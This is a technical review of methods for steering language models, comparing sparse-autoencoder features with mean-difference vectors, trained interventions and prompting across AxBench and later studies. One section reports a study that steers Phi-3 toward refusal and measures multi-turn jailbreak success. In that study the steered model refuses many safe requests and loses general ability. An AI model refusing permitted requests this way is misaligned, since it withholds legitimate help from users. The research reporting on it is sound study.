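A few concepts with high scores can raise a method's average even if it loses to another method on most concepts. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared each method with the SAE on each concept. A tie counts as half a win, so a method identical to the SAE would have a win rate of 50%.

A separate test measured concept detection by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text with the concept higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows averages over the same four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which again covers only the 2B model.

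| Method | Win rate against SAE | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.5% | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 89.0% | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 88.8% | – |
| LoRA | 82.5% | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 81.8% | 0.938 |
| DiffMean | 58.7% | 0.942 |
| SAE | 50.0% | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 48.8% | 0.917 |
| LAT | 45.8% | 0.712 |
| PCA | 43.1% | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 43.0% | 0.940 |
| SSV | 34.3% | 0.912 |

The win rates here come from the table in *AxBench*, where the averages match the results for the individual layers. The paper's text gives different win rates, 61.6% for DiffMean and 88.0% for ReFT-r1.

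A win rate of 58.7% means that, per 500 concepts, DiffMean beat the SAE on 87 more concepts than it lost on. At layer 31 of the 9B model, DiffMean's win rate was 52.2%, a margin of 22 concepts, which could be chance. ReFT-r1's lowest win rate at any layer was 76.0%, so it beat SAE features on most concepts.

The win rates also give a rough idea of whether the SAE's successes are spread across all features or concentrated in a few, which its average score doesn't show. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the SSV averaged 0.001, so it can have scored above 0 on at most three concepts. Nearly every comparison at that layer was therefore either a tie at 0 or a win for the SAE. The SSV's win rate was 32.0%, almost all of it from ties, which count as half a win each, so about 64% of the comparisons were ties. The SAE must have scored above 0 on the other 36% or so.

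At that layer the SAE averaged 0.151, so roughly one reply in eight succeeded if a typical success scores 1.2. For 36% of the concepts, at least one of the five test replies succeeded. That share would have been about half if all features had been equally likely to succeed, and about an eighth if each feature had either always worked or never worked. Some features therefore steer much better than others, which leaves room for better selection, but even the good ones are far from reliable.

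The order is quite different for detection. DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1 score highest, with no statistically significant difference between them, and the SAE is far behind at 0.695. Even a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, probably because a language model writing texts to include a concept tends to repeat telltale words. The SAE also did poorly when Wu and colleagues added other texts until only about 1% contained the concept. How well a direction detects a concept is evidently a poor predictor of how well it steers, since SAE-A detects concepts far better than the SAE but steers slightly worse, and the linear probe is excellent at detection but very poor at steering.

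### The conditions behind the scores

For the 2B model, Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version with SAEs that Google had trained on the base model, the version before instruction training, because no SAEs existed for the instruction-tuned one. Instruction training changes a model's activations somewhat, so the base-model SAEs may fit them less well. The directions for DiffMean and the trained methods came from the instruction-tuned model itself. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the low SAE scores. The 9B SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned model and had about 131,000 features instead of 16,000, yet they scored 0.191 and 0.140, close to the 0.177 and 0.151 on the 2B model.

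The tuning may have put some other methods at a disadvantage. For the methods that learn a dictionary of labelled directions, Wu and colleagues chose the training settings that best detected concepts, but performance on detection often differs from performance on steering. DiffMean has almost nothing to tune, but ReFT-r1 and the SSV might have scored higher with settings chosen for steering. This could explain part of prompting's lead over ReFT-r1, but not why the SAE scored below ReFT-r1.

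The SAE score also depends on the feature labels, because Wu and colleagues used them to pick the features. They acknowledge that the narrow, token-level labels partly explain the SAEs' poor performance. Their result therefore applies to SAE features as a user would have found them on Neuronpedia in November 2024, when they collected the labels.

The ranking has changed since publication. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* repeats the steering scores and adds later methods. It labels the steering figures as win rates, but they are overall scores, so the SAE's 0.165 doesn't mean it won 16.5% of comparisons. The top entry is HyperSteer, a network that generates a steering intervention from the user's prompt and a description of the concept. Its average of 0.917 covers only layer 20 of each model. Prompting averages 0.903 on that layer, so HyperSteer leads by 0.014, not by the 0.023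 difference between their leaderboard averages. Two later SAE entries, which choose their features differently, score well above 0.165.

All of these scores come from two models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues wanted models with ready-made SAEs and published feature labels, so they excluded the larger Gemma-2-27B, which lacked public labels. Prompting's score rose by about half from the 2B model to the 9B model, while the scores for SAE features and DiffMean hardly changed. Two sizes are too few to tell whether that gap would keep growing in larger models.

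## Whether the same order appears on other tasks and models

AxBench covers one task, adding a concept to a reply, on two sizes of one model. Other researchers have used SAE features to swap a name in a sentence, keep a programming construct out of code, make a model refuse harmful requests, and shift its opinions or personality. Prompting is still hard to beat on most of these tasks, but SAE features sometimes do better than mean-difference vectors or other supervised directions. In several of these studies, however, the researchers tuned the SAE features much more carefully than the competing methods.

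### Adding a concept

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made the comparison closest to AxBench, independently of it, in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They steered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B towards ten simple topics, such as chess, coffee and yoga. Their 210 prompts, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished", could be continued on almost any topic. They counted steering as successful if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens, and had a language model rate the text's coherence.

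The paper's steering vectors are DiffMean vectors, made by subtracting average activations over 200 pairs of sentences. The paper also tests two methods that AxBench doesn't include, the logit lens and the tuned lens. A model uses a matrix to convert its final activation into a score for each token. The logit lens runs that matrix approximately in reverse to get a direction for a chosen token, such as "yoga", without labelled examples. The tuned lens does the same but adds a learned transformation.

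Prompting gave the best combination of success and coherence. The two lenses came next, with success rates of about 50% and 60% and coherence within one point of the average for unsteered text. SAE features, linear probes and DiffMean vectors did much worse and needed larger changes to the activations to reach reasonable success rates. ReFT-r1, which Bhalla and colleagues could test only on Gemma 2 2B, introduced the topic more often than the lenses for a change of the same size, but the lenses kept the text more coherent. As in AxBench, prompting came first, and SAE features and DiffMean vectors were both weak. Neither of these two was clearly better than the other.

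The lenses had an advantage in this test because they raise the probability of the word it counts. A reply about stretching and breathing exercises would fail unless it contained the word "yoga". This advantage largely disappears for broader concepts. The researchers had to combine ten tokens to represent religion, and they found no way to steer towards French with the logit lens. Prompting generally did best on religion, gendered language and French, and none of the other methods worked consistently across models and concepts.

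The SAEs had a disadvantage that they don't have in AxBench. AxBench adds a feature's direction to the original activation, which keeps everything the SAE fails to capture. Bhalla and colleagues instead replaced the activation $x$ with the SAE's reconstruction, in which they had set the chosen feature to a multiple of the strongest one. They measured the size of the resulting change as

$$\frac{\|\hat{x}' - x\|}{\|x\|},$$

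where $\hat{x}'$ is the edited reconstruction. In the earlier invented example, the SAE rebuilt $(3, 4)$ as $(2.7, 3.6)$. That is a change of $0.5 / 5 = 0.1$ before any steering, and it does nothing to introduce the concept. DiffMean vectors don't have this cost.

Bhalla and colleagues mainly blame the feature labels for the SAEs' results. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to respond to beans. They attribute the weak results of DiffMean and the probes to accidental differences between the two sets of sentences. Every probe classified its test sentences perfectly, but, as in AxBench, this didn't make the probes good at steering.

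The directions of the edits suggest another explanation. SAE edits were somewhat similar to DiffMean and probe edits but almost at right angles to the lens edits, even on topics where all the methods succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAEs, DiffMean and probes mostly capture text the model has already processed, while the lenses capture the text it is about to generate.

### Swapping a name

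SAE features came much closer to mean-difference vectors in a narrow test on GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) tried to edit the model's activations so that it would behave as if the sentence had begun "When Mike and John".

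For their supervised method, they calculated a direction for each name,

$$v_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{Mary}) - \text{mean}(a),$$

where the first mean covers activations $a$ on sentences with Mary as the indirect object and the second covers all the sentences. The edit then replaces $a$ with $a - v_{\text{Mary}} + v_{\text{Mike}}$. The SAE edit similarly removes one feature that was active on the original sentence and adds one that was active on the sentence about Mike. The researchers compared the model's predictions after each edit with its predictions when they inserted the actual activations from the sentence about Mike. They made these edits in the outputs of several attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between token positions, rather than in the residual stream.

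Standard SAEs performed much worse than the supervised directions, but gated SAEs, a newer design, nearly matched them. Top-k SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each activation, did better than gated SAEs in most tests. Their $k$ was set to 3, the number of attributes the researchers thought mattered in each sentence (the two names and their order).

This result is weak evidence about steering from a feature label, because Makelov, Lange and Nanda chose new features for each sentence by checking which ones brought the activation closest to that of the sentence about Mike. Someone who wants a model to write about bridges has no target activation to compare against. When the researchers instead chose features by how reliably they identified a particular name, the edits still worked but were noticeably less accurate. The dictionaries were also highly specialized, since the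 researchers trained each one for 2,000 passes over 20,000 sentences of this one type.

The study does show how much the quality of an SAE can matter. The team's earlier paper, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), found that SAE features controlled the model less successfully than supervised ones on the same task. The researchers later called that comparison unfair because they had made little effort to optimize the SAEs. They then improved the training and selected the SAEs that gave the best edits. In the version of the paper presented at ICLR 2025, Makelov and colleagues describe gated and top-k SAEs as competitive with supervised features on that task.

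### Keeping regular expressions out of code

The best-known practical success of SAE steering was at a company that used language models to write fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to look for bugs. The company wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, but the models kept using them. According to *Sam Marks's Shortform*, the company had already tried and given up on better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers.

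In "SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task" (*sieve coding*), Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to detect regular expressions and steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct away from them. They compared this with supervised probes, whose directions came from datasets prepared for the purpose, and reported that the SAEs did better. The researchers trained the SAEs for this problem at Tilde Research and released them. The SAEs cover three layers of the model, and training them on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions took about nine hours on an A100 GPU.

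Suppressing a narrow behavior is probably easier for an SAE feature than adding a concept. The behavior is already in the model's output, so a feature that detects it well can be used to decide when to intervene. AxBench doesn't use this ability because it steers at every token towards a concept that the reply would normally lack. In its detection test, however, features chosen for how well they detected a concept performed nearly as well as the best methods. Regular expressions are also easy to define and to check for in code.

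Marks wrote that, if the result held up, this was the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had run into in practice. The result doesn't contradict AxBench. Linear probes steered even worse than SAE features on that benchmark, so they are not very hard to beat. The only evidence that prompting failed is the company's own experience, and it's hard to know how thorough its attempts were. The company had not put the SAE method into production.

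### Making a model refuse

Refusal is a broader behavior than avoiding regular expressions, because harmful requests can concern almost anything. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) looked for a feature that would make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini refuse more harmful requests. They asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active as it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They amplified candidates from this group on 250 questions from Wild Guard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, and kept the feature that most consistently raised refusals of unsafe requests.

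They compared this feature with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying, and with attention steering, which makes some of the model's attention heads focus on that prompt. The table gives the results in percent. The multi-turn attacks use several messages to try to get a harmful answer from the model, so a lower success rate is better. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

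| Method | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Multi-turn attack success | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 55.9 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| System prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 67.7 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| SAE feature, clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 42.7 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| SAE feature, clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

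The SAE feature was far better than the system prompt at making the model refuse unsafe requests, but it didn't help the model tell unsafe requests from safe ones. At a clamp value of 10, it raised refusals of unsafe requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of safe requests by 35. The system prompt raised them by 11 and 12 points, so it too made the model more cautious in general. The feature did better on a second benchmark, XSTest. At the same clamp value, the model refused 36% of safe requests, compared with 55% under the system prompt, although with the feature it also refused slightly fewer unsafe ones.

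The largest difference is in general ability. The system prompt left scores on MMLU and GSM8K almost unchanged, while steering with the feature lowered MMLU by 10 points and GSM8K by 13 at the weaker setting. At the stronger setting, the MMLU score fell to 36%, where random guessing would give 25%. The steered model gave more wrong answers, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues found no case where it had refused a benchmark question.

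To test whether refusal was a special case, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy. This could lower benchmark scores even more than steering refusal did, and in one reply the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The lower scores therefore seem to come from the steering method rather than from safety behavior. In a shorter test on Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised refusals of unsafe Wild Guard requests by 20 points and refusals of safe ones by only 9, but the MMLU score still fell by 9 points.

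O'Brien and colleagues tuned the feature more carefully than the system prompt. They searched over features and clamp values using questions from one of the benchmarks they later reported, but tested only one wording of the prompt. They didn't test a mean-difference vector, so the study can't show whether one would have done less damage.

### Shifting opinions

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) also measured side effects, using 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all of them, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well at steering factors between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Within that range, turning up a feature for balanced perspectives lowered the overall bias score on BBQ, a social bias test, by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%. Steering with a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10%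 and the age bias score by 13%, although its label might suggest that gender bias would fall.

Political questions allow a rough comparison with prompting. Steering a pro-life feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The study's appendix, *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), reports that this share ranged from 12.8% to 83.0% across five prompts that assigned the model a view on abortion, a spread of 70 points. On immigration, the prompts produced a spread of 51 points. The feature for immigrants taking jobs from native workers changed those answers by only 3.9 points, although less obviously related features changed them by up to about 25 points.

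Prompting and feature steering both had side effects. Steering with the pro-life feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, or 0.43 points for every point of its effect on abortion answers. The abortion prompts shifted immigration answers across a range of 35 points, a similar ratio of 0.5. The prompts' effects were also unpredictable. Telling the model that it was strongly against abortion produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than telling it that it was generally against abortion (83%), so better wording might have had a larger effect.

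Anthropic describes the side effects of the two methods as comparable and cautions that its prompting experiments were limited. It didn't test mean-difference vectors.

### Shifting personality traits

*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) includes a mean-difference method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), which here compares responses with and without a given personality trait. The researchers steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to reason, along five such traits. The model then took a multiple-choice personality test, and its score for a trait is the percentage of valid answers that express it.

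The table also includes a method called P², which *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* doesn't explain. The name matches Personality Prompting, an earlier procedure for writing prompts that give a model a certain trait, so P² is probably a prompting baseline. Each cell gives two scores, one for steering towards the trait and one for steering away from it.

| Trait | Unsteered | SAE feature | CAA | P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
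| Agreeableness | 70.5 | 78.5 / 62.8 | 80.7 / 42.2 | 75.8 / 61.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.0 | 90.4 / 82.9 | 71.5 / 76.3 | 86.1 / 82.2 |
| Extraversion | 44.6 | 66.1 / 39.7 | 29.5 / 14.3 | 57.2 / 21.5 |
| Neuroticism | 21.2 | 44.1 / 10.2 | 92.9 / 12.7 | 22.1 / 12.6 |
| Openness | 52.1 | 54.4 / 51.6 | 61.4 / 35.2 | 61.6 / 40.3 |

The SAE features moved every trait in the intended direction, though openness barely changed, and at least 94% of the answers remained valid. CAA changed agreeableness and openness much more, also with few invalid answers, but it lowered conscientiousness and extraversion whichever way the researchers steered. Its score of 92.9 for neuroticism is misleading because only 14% of the answers were valid. In one invalid answer, the model repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck in the situation.

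Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAE steering is more stable and performs better than CAA. However, they chose the strength for the SAE features by testing its effect on this model, while for CAA they used a fixed strength of 2, following earlier work on other models. They also applied CAA at the layers where they had found their SAE features, which may not be the best layers for CAA. Applying a vector too strongly would be expected to cause a collapse into repetition, so a lower strength might have kept the neuroticism answers valid. The comparison therefore shows that SAE features worked more reliably than an untuned mean-difference vector, but not that they would beat a tuned one.

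The comparison with P² is closer. On average, the gap between steering towards a trait and away from it was 17.2 points for the SAE features and 17.1 for P². The SAE feature had a much larger effect on neuroticism, and P² on extraversion and openness. If P² is a prompting method, this is one of the few results where SAE features match prompting overall.

Part of the SAE features' success comes from how Zhang and colleagues selected them. They found candidates using 500 pairs of contrasting sentences per trait, so these features needed labelled data, as CAA does. They then steered with each candidate and kept only those that changed the model's replies as intended. Three psychologists checked 723 candidates and judged that only 138 (19%) had a valid effect. One rejected feature was active in 88% of the conscientious examples and only 10% of the others, but steering with it at strengths from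 −5 to 5 barely changed the model's reply.

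## Choosing features by their effect on the output

SAE features may have scored so low on AxBench because Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong ones. They took each concept from a feature's label and steered with that feature, but another feature in the same dictionary might have steered towards the concept much better.

AxBench tried to find such a feature with a method called SAE-A. For each feature, SAE-A takes the highest activation on each training example and calculates how well these values separate texts with the concept from texts without it. It then steers with the feature that separates them best. The selected features detected concepts much better than the labelled ones, but the average steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157, a change small enough to be due to chance.

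Arad and colleagues argue that the dictionaries do contain good steering features but that a detection test is a poor way to find them, so they choose features by their effect on the model's output. The other possibility is that the dictionaries may contain no good steering feature for most of the concepts.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect the tokens it writes next. They tell them apart with the help of the logit lens. Bhalla and colleagues ran the logit lens in reverse, from a token to a direction. Here it runs forward, from a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ to a score for every token in the vocabulary:

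$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^\top\, \text{LN}(d_i),$$

where LN is the rescaling that the model applies to its final activation, and $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the result into token scores. Arad and colleagues keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. For a bridge feature, these might include "bridge", "Bridges" and the word for a bridge in other languages.

The input score compares these 20 tokens with the ones that activate the feature. The researchers take 20 to 100 sentences from Neuronpedia on which the feature is strongly active and find the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of these tokens that are also among the 20. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the 20 tokens.

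One of the paper's examples, a feature at layer 8, shows how different the input and output scores can be. Its top tokens are variants of "primary" and it is most active on the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. The researchers steered with it after the opening "She saw a". At medium steering strength, the model wrote about a teacher, and at high strength it repeated "school", with an occasional "primary". Steering seems to have had the same effect as adding "primary" to the end of the opening, so the model continued with words that usually follow it.

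A feature at layer 22 has variants of "hair" as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to write a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair, but when the strength was too high, the model only repeated "hair".

A label based on the texts that activate the first feature would describe it accurately but mislead anyone who wanted to steer with it. SAE-A would be misleading in the same way, because a feature that is active on every "primary" detects the word very well.

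A few features have high input and output scores, but they tend to produce words that often accompany their top token instead of the token itself. A feature with "contact" as its top token made the model write "lenses", and one with "mission" made it write "statement". Arad and colleagues suspect that such features are worse for steering than their output scores imply.

### Calculating the output score

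To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and record the probability of every possible next token. They then run the prompt again with the feature amplified by ten times the strongest feature activation on that prompt. In each run, they find the highest-ranked of the feature's 20 tokens and multiply its probability $p$ by a weight that depends on its rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens:

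$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

The output score is the difference between the two runs:

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}} .$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the highest-ranked token of a bridge feature is "bridge". Without steering, "bridge" ranks 5,000th with a probability of 0.000002, so $P_{\text{unsteered}} = 0.95 \times 0.000002 = 0.0000019$. With the feature amplified, "bridge" ranks third with a probability of 0.12. The weight rises from 0.95 to 0.99997, and the output score is very close to 0.12.

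The rank makes little difference in practice, because any token with a substantial probability is already near the top of the ranking. The unsteered term is also negligible for a neutral prompt, so the researchers can skip the unsteered run. The output score is therefore almost the same as the probability of the feature's best token when the feature is amplified.

This method needs no example texts for the concept and takes about six seconds per feature on one A40 GPU, or a little over a day for a dictionary of 16,000 features. But it doesn't use the feature's label. A feature with a high output score strongly promotes certain tokens, which may have nothing to do with the intended concept.

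Arad and colleagues first tested the output score on 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They steered with each feature after 50 neutral openings and counted how often any of its 20 tokens appeared in the next 20 tokens. These tokens appeared an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all the features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random, instead of those scoring below 0.9, made no significant difference. This test favors the output score because the score and the measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more demanding test because its judge compares each reply with the feature's label.

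### Where output features occur in the model

Output features are concentrated in the later layers. In the first half of both models, features tend to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Both scores are low in the layers that follow, until the last third, where input scores are near zero and output scores are much higher. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAEs mostly capture text the model has already processed, and these results fit that suspicion only for the earlier part of the model.

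Choosing a late layer is therefore a crude way of choosing output features, and filtering by output score still improves on it. When Arad and colleagues kept only features from the later layers, the average count rose to about 0.8 per text. Filtering those features by output score raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4.

Based on this pattern, SAE steering should work better at layer 31 of the 42-layer 9B model than at layer 20. But AxBench found lower SAE scores at the later layer of both models. A shortage of output features can't be the only reason these scores were low, or the later layers would have done better.

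### The filter on AxBench

Arad and colleagues then used the Concept500 data for Gemma-2-9B. They kept AxBench's feature for each concept but dropped concepts whose feature had an output score below a threshold. The table gives the mean overall score for the remaining concepts.

| Minimum output score | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
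| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from filtering as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered scores with AxBench's original scores of 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31. The strictest filter raised their own unfiltered scores by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three-quarters of the rise from AxBench's 0.140 to their filtered 0.470 came before any filtering.

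The paper also compares the filtered scores with AxBench's results for other methods. At layer 31, the SAE scores 0.470, compared with 0.401 for ReFT-r1 and 0.158 for DiffMean. At layer 20, the paper reports that the SAE reaches 90.7% of the score of the best method that steers through the model's activations, but that figure is the ratio to LoRA's 0.602. The SAE's score is 87% of ReFT-r1's 0.630 and 70% of LoReFT's 0.777. Prompting scores about twice as high as the SAE at both layers (1.075 and 1.072).

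### Why the unfiltered scores were already higher

These comparisons are valid only if both sets of scores are on the same scale, and the unfiltered results suggest they aren't. The same concepts and features scored 0.293 and 0.387 in one study and 0.191 and 0.140 in the other. Arad and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from a different sample of instructions or from instability in the language model's ratings. Their procedure also differs from AxBench's in several ways.

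One of these differences, the order of averaging, can only raise Arad and colleagues' scores. AxBench and Jørgensen and Hansen take the harmonic mean of each reply's three ratings, then average over replies. Arad and colleagues first average each rating over a concept's five test replies, then take the harmonic mean of the three averages. Suppose the concept is bridges, and four replies answer the question perfectly but never mention bridges, so each scores 0 for concept, 2 for instruct and 2 for fluency. The fifth rambles about bridges and ignores the question, scoring 2, 0 and 1. Every reply has a zero, so AxBench's method gives the concept a score of 0. Arad and colleagues' method averages the ratings to 0.4, 1.6 and 1.8, whose harmonic mean is 0.82.

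No reply in this example succeeded, yet the feature gets a score that few single-direction methods reach on AxBench. For any set of ratings, averaging each rating across replies before combining them gives a score at least as high as combining the ratings for each reply and then averaging. The increase is probably large for SAE features, since most of their replies get a zero on at least one rating.

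The instructions may also have raised the scores. Arad and colleagues matched them to the type of concept, using school mathematics problems for mathematical concepts and Alpaca-Eval requests for code. A reply to a mathematics problem will often contain numbers or equations without any steering, so a feature labelled "mathematical expressions" could score well even if it had no effect on the output. Arad and colleagues also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, which could have moved the scores in either direction.

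Two other differences probably lowered the scores. Like Bhalla and colleagues, Arad and colleagues replaced the original activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, which loses whatever the SAE failed to capture. They also chose the steering factor without using the judge. For each factor, they divided the number of times the feature's 20 tokens appeared by the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, and picked the factor with the highest result. This method favors readable text with the right tokens but doesn't account for the label or the instruction, which both affect the final score.

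Dictionary size is a less likely cause. Arad and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,000 features for their main analysis and don't give a size for the AxBench test. AxBench's features for the 9B model come from dictionaries of about 131,000. But a feature's number identifies it only within its own dictionary, so a test on AxBench's pairs of concepts and features would have had to use AxBench's dictionaries.

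Later studies that follow AxBench's scoring more closely have not found such high unfiltered scores. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained new SAEs on three models, scored each reply separately and got averages of 0.133 to 0.171. *From Input to Output* (2026) gives 0.140 for AxBench's own features at layer 20 of the 2B model, close to the original 0.151. Arad and colleagues' higher unfiltered scores therefore probably come from their procedure. Their filtered scores can be compared with their unfiltered ones, but not with AxBench's scores for ReFT-r1 or LoRA.

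### The concepts that filtering removes

The filter also limits the SAE scores to the concepts that remain, while AxBench's scores for DiffMean, ReFT-r1 and prompting cover all 500 concepts at each layer. Arad and colleagues don't report how many concepts remain. They say only that a threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of the random features in their earlier test.

The scores set an upper limit on how many concepts remain after filtering, provided that the filtered and unfiltered averages use the same replies. At layer 20, the 500 concepts have a total score of $500 \times 0.293 = 146.5$. No concept can score below 0, so the remaining ones can't add up to more than this. Since they average 0.546, there can be at most 268 of them. The same calculation for layer 31 gives at most 411. The real number at layer 20 is probably much lower, because most features near the middle of the model have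 output scores close to zero. The dip from 0.373 to 0.338 before the jump to 0.546 also suggests that some of these averages depend on few concepts.

The filter can't raise the average score for someone who needs all 500 concepts. If each rejected concept counts as a 0, the filtered method can't average more than the 0.293 it scored at layer 20 without the filter. The filter identifies features that are unlikely to work, but doesn't supply better ones for the same concepts. Calculating output scores for several candidate features per concept and steering with the best would help, but the AxBench test covers only one.

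Other methods might also do better on the concepts that remain. A feature with a high output score promotes particular tokens, so its concept is often concrete, such as hair. Concrete concepts are probably also easier for DiffMean and prompting than, say, a pattern of punctuation. Scores for those methods on the same reduced list would show whether they do better, but Arad and colleagues compare their results only with the published averages.

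*From Input to Output* accounts for the concepts a filter discards by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts retained. It tests the output score and a filter of its own on 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using the same replies for both. Its own filter uses a language model to predict whether a feature is likely to steer well, based on descriptions of what activates the feature and what amplifying it does to the text. The area under the curve for this filter was 23.2% larger than with no filter and 30.5% larger than for the output score, so the output score's area was about 6% smaller than with no filter.

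This result seriously weakens the case for the output score, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. The area under the curve covers every threshold, so a filter that helps only when it is very strict raises the area only slightly. The test also used a layer about three-quarters of the way through the model, and Arad and colleagues found only a modest benefit at a similar depth in the 9B model. *From Input to Output* also promotes a competing filter, and its results cover one layer of one model.

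### Selecting by the change in confidence

Wang and colleagues propose a different measure, Δ Token Confidence, which needs no list of tokens. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's certainty about the next token. For a set of next-token probabilities, they define

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{(i)},$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the largest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the second largest, and so on. Despite the name, a lower value means that the model is more confident. The selection measure is the change that the feature causes:

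$$\Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}} .$$

The researchers set $k$ to 1, so they compare only the probability of the most likely token before and after amplifying the feature, even if that token changes. If the top probability after the prompt "From my experience," rises from 0.2 to 0.8, then $\Delta C_1 = \log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. If it falls to 0.05 instead, the result is $+1.39$. They look for large changes in either direction.

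The measure was tested on 90 SAEs, 30 each for Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and was attached to a layer near the middle of its model. The steering test followed AxBench, but with 100 concepts per SAE and only six steering factors. The table gives the average steering scores.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
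| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Δ Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features by output score improved results here by 71% to 80% over using all the features. This is better evidence for the output score than the original AxBench comparison, because a separate team used new SAEs, included a model outside the Gemma family and scored replies with AxBench's method.

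Δ Token Confidence did better still. In Wang and colleagues' scores, its gains over the output score on the three models are 41%, 37% and 13%, or about 30% on average. They report an average gain of 52.52%, seemingly because they subtracted one percentage increase from another. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, Δ Token Confidence improved on the unselected features by 147% and the output score improved on them by 75%, a difference of about 71 percentage points. The differences average nearly 53 points across the three models.

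Even the 30% is probably too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tested several subsets of features, some with one to five features and others with a larger share from either end of the ranking, and kept the one that steered best. A small subset can score well by luck, so picking the best of many would raise the average even if the ranking were random. They also used the output score to choose subsets of the same size, but without the same chance to test several and keep the best.

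The measure ignores what a feature makes the model write, so it is surprising that it works at all. A feature that made the model almost certain to write a comma would score very well. The measure may work because many features hardly affect the output, so removing them is already a large improvement. It can't correct a wrong label, so researchers have to describe the features again to fix those.

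### Whether interpretable features steer better

Wang and colleagues also used the 90 SAEs to test the assumption that features people can understand are good for steering. They measured interpretability by having a language model write a description of each feature from example passages, then use the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the feature. An SAE's interpretability score is the average accuracy of these predictions over 100 features.

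Kendall's rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This measure compares every pair of SAEs. It is 1 if the more interpretable SAE always steers better, −1 if it always steers worse, and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. If there were no ties, a value of 0.298 means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for SAEs with few active features per token.

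This correlation compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether the best-described features within a dictionary are the best ones to steer with. The tests by Arad and colleagues are more informative about single features. Their input score reflects how closely a feature matches particular words in the text, although it doesn't measure interpretability. Features with high input scores rarely had high output scores.

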